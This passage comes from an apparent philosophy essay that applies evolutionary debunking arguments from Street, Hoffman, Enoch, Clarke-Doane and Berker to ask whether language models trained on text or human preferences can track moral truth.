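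Preference training resembles Street's picture of natural selection more than next-token prediction does. The evolved feeling that one should help a child promoted reproduction by making people help. Similarly, preference training rewards how a model responds to a situation, whether or not the model represents the situation correctly. A pure predictor, by contrast, does not have to do what it predicts. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* gives the example of friendliness, which a system can understand and imitate without being friendly. We should therefore be more suspicious of a moral verdict that a model learned because it earned approval than of a feature it learned because it helped predict people's verdicts.

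### When useful categories ignore the true order

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has a more general reason for doubting that selection favours accuracy. On his interface theory of perception, our senses evolved to guide useful behaviour, and what they show us need not resemble the world, just as a blue icon on a computer screen helps us open a file that isn't blue. He and his colleagues support the theory with games in which perceivers tuned to payoffs do better than those tuned to the truth.

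For example, suppose the amount of water in a territory is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An animal thrives if the amount is between 25 and 75, but dies of thirst below that range and drowns above it. It sees two territories and must choose one, but it can have only two perceptual categories.

One perceiver divides territories into low (below 50) and high. Everything it calls high contains more water than everything it calls low. But half the territories in each category are deadly, so its categories don't help it choose, and it survives half the time. The other divides them into middling and extreme, so it can't tell a drought from a flood. But it fails only if both territories are extreme, which happens a quarter of the time, so it survives 75% of the time.

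The standard objection is that animals do more than one thing with what they perceive. Suppose the animal sometimes needs a wet territory for fishing, with more than 50 units of water, and sometimes a dry one for nesting, with less than 50. Each perceiver now has these chances of choosing correctly:

| Task | Low/high categories | Middling/extreme categories |
|---|---|---|
| Find a middling territory | 50% | 75% |
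| Find a wet territory | 75% | 50% |
| Find a dry territory | 75% | 50% |

If the three tasks are equally common, the order-preserving perceiver succeeds about 67% of the time and the other about 58%. The order-preserving perceiver does better whenever fewer than half the tasks call for a middling amount. An animal with four categories, divided at 25, 50 and 75, could score 75% on all three tasks, so some of the conflict between payoff and truth came from allowing only two categories.

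The objection is good but limited. An animal that faces varied tasks benefits from detecting any difference that matters to at least one of them, but it still won't detect differences that matter to none. The networks that seemed to group Othello boards by their legal next moves behaved like Hoffman's perceivers.

To predict text as varied as court reports, advice columns and family quarrels, a network needs to represent more than whether people approve. It helps to represent how serious they think an offence is, what excuses they accept and who they think deserves blame. This variety should make the network's picture of human moral judgment more accurate. But training on text does not reward a network for representing a difference between moral truth and moral judgment if that difference never affects the text. Preference training rewards fewer distinctions. If raters disliked replies that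 were either too harsh or too lenient, a system with few categories might group the two together, although they are opposites.

### Can something else connect belief and truth?

David Enoch, who thinks that moral truths have no causal effects, answers evolutionary debunkers with a third-factor explanation. If survival is at least somewhat good, things that promote it tend to be good too. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing those things, so moral beliefs would roughly match moral truths, although neither caused the other.

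If people's values are roughly right for Enoch's reason, and training a predictor makes its concept match those values, the concept will be roughly right too. Applying this argument to preference training also requires assuming that raters approve of good replies. Researchers can test part of that assumption by asking raters separately for their moral opinions and comparing these with the replies they prefer.

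Andreas Mogensen objects that Enoch has only moved the coincidence, because we now have to explain why what natural selection favors happens to be good, instead of why our beliefs happen to match the moral truth. Enoch accepts that some coincidence remains but thinks his account is worth accepting anyway. A critic might also worry that anyone could easily make the same move. Street imagines people who had evolved more like lions, among whom males felt that they should kill offspring that were not their own. Their philosophers could say that spreading one's own lineage is somewhat good and conclude that their moral beliefs were roughly right.

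### Could the belief easily have been false?

Justin Clarke-Doane argues that learning about a belief's origin undermines the belief only if it gives us reason to think either that we would have held the belief even if it had been false, or that we could easily have had a false belief instead. Many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different, just as 7 could not have failed to be prime. It is then hard to make sense of what we would have believed if those truths had been different, so the debunker must show that we could easily have had different moral beliefs. A very strong evolutionary explanation would help the realist, because if evolution made our moral beliefs nearly inevitable, and they are true, we could not easily have had false ones.

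This reply also affects the transposed argument, which supposes that the moral truth could vary while the texts stay the same. *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking* acknowledges that naturalists have made such claims hard to defend, but describes a way around the problem. Even if no possible world has the same natural facts as ours and different moral facts, we can conceive of one without contradiction, and our moral intuitions there would be the same. A debunker can likewise say that the network's concept would be the same there.

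Clarke-Doane's tests also may not cover every way of undermining a belief. Suppose a thermometer is stuck at 20 °C in a room that, unknown to us, could not be at any other temperature. The reading could not easily have been false, but if we discovered that the thermometer was stuck, we would still be right to stop relying on it until we had checked the temperature some other way.

Engineers can retrain a network to test how easily its moral verdicts could have been different, but nobody can rerun human evolution to test the same thing about our values. Engineers could vary the random starting point, the texts and the raters, and see which verdicts change. If hiring raters from another country reversed a verdict, at least one version of the model would be wrong, assuming there is a single correct answer. If nothing changed the verdict, every version might still have learned the same error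 from the same human sources.

### Does the argument undermine too much?

A debunking argument that worked against every belief would not threaten morality in particular. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common objection of this kind. If natural selection undermines realism about reasons for action, it should also undermine realism about reasons for belief, since it influenced our judgments about evidence too. But it is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Hoffman's theory invites a similar objection, because we know about evolution partly by looking at fossils and living animals.

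Selim Berker adds that we can't show any of our basic faculties to be reliable without relying on them. He imagines a history book of unknown origin that contains a story about people checking such books and destroying the inaccurate ones. The story gives us no reason to trust the book. Likewise, our scientific account of why eyesight is reliable depends on what scientists saw.

Street's defenders can accept this and still distinguish sight from moral judgment. If we start by trusting our eyes, we learn how light from a tree reaches them and why animals benefit from seeing trees, and nothing in this account gives us a new reason to doubt what we see. But if the adaptive link account is right, our moral judgments would have helped our ancestors whether or not they were true, and we learn this even if we start by trusting those judgments. The difference is less clear for judgments about evidence,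 so the charge is stronger there.

Networks make part of this problem easier. The transposed argument applies to a language model's concept of a prime number as well as its concept of wrongness, since both lowered the loss on a fixed body of text. If that were enough to discredit a concept, it would discredit both. But we can check the model's answers about primes by testing numbers for divisors, and its beliefs about trees by surveying a forest. To check its moral verdicts, we would have to use human moral judgments, including some that may have influenced the training text.

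Some human judgments may be better for this purpose than others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection can explain our partiality to family but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally, which they attribute to reason. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, develops the idea that debunking may undermine only some moral judgments, by comparing them with folk and theoretical judgments about nature. Untrained intuitions about how objects fall can be wrong without casting doubt on mechanics. But physicists test mechanics by measuring falling objects, whereas someone who argues for equal concern has to start from judgments such as that suffering is bad, and Street would ask where those judgments came from.
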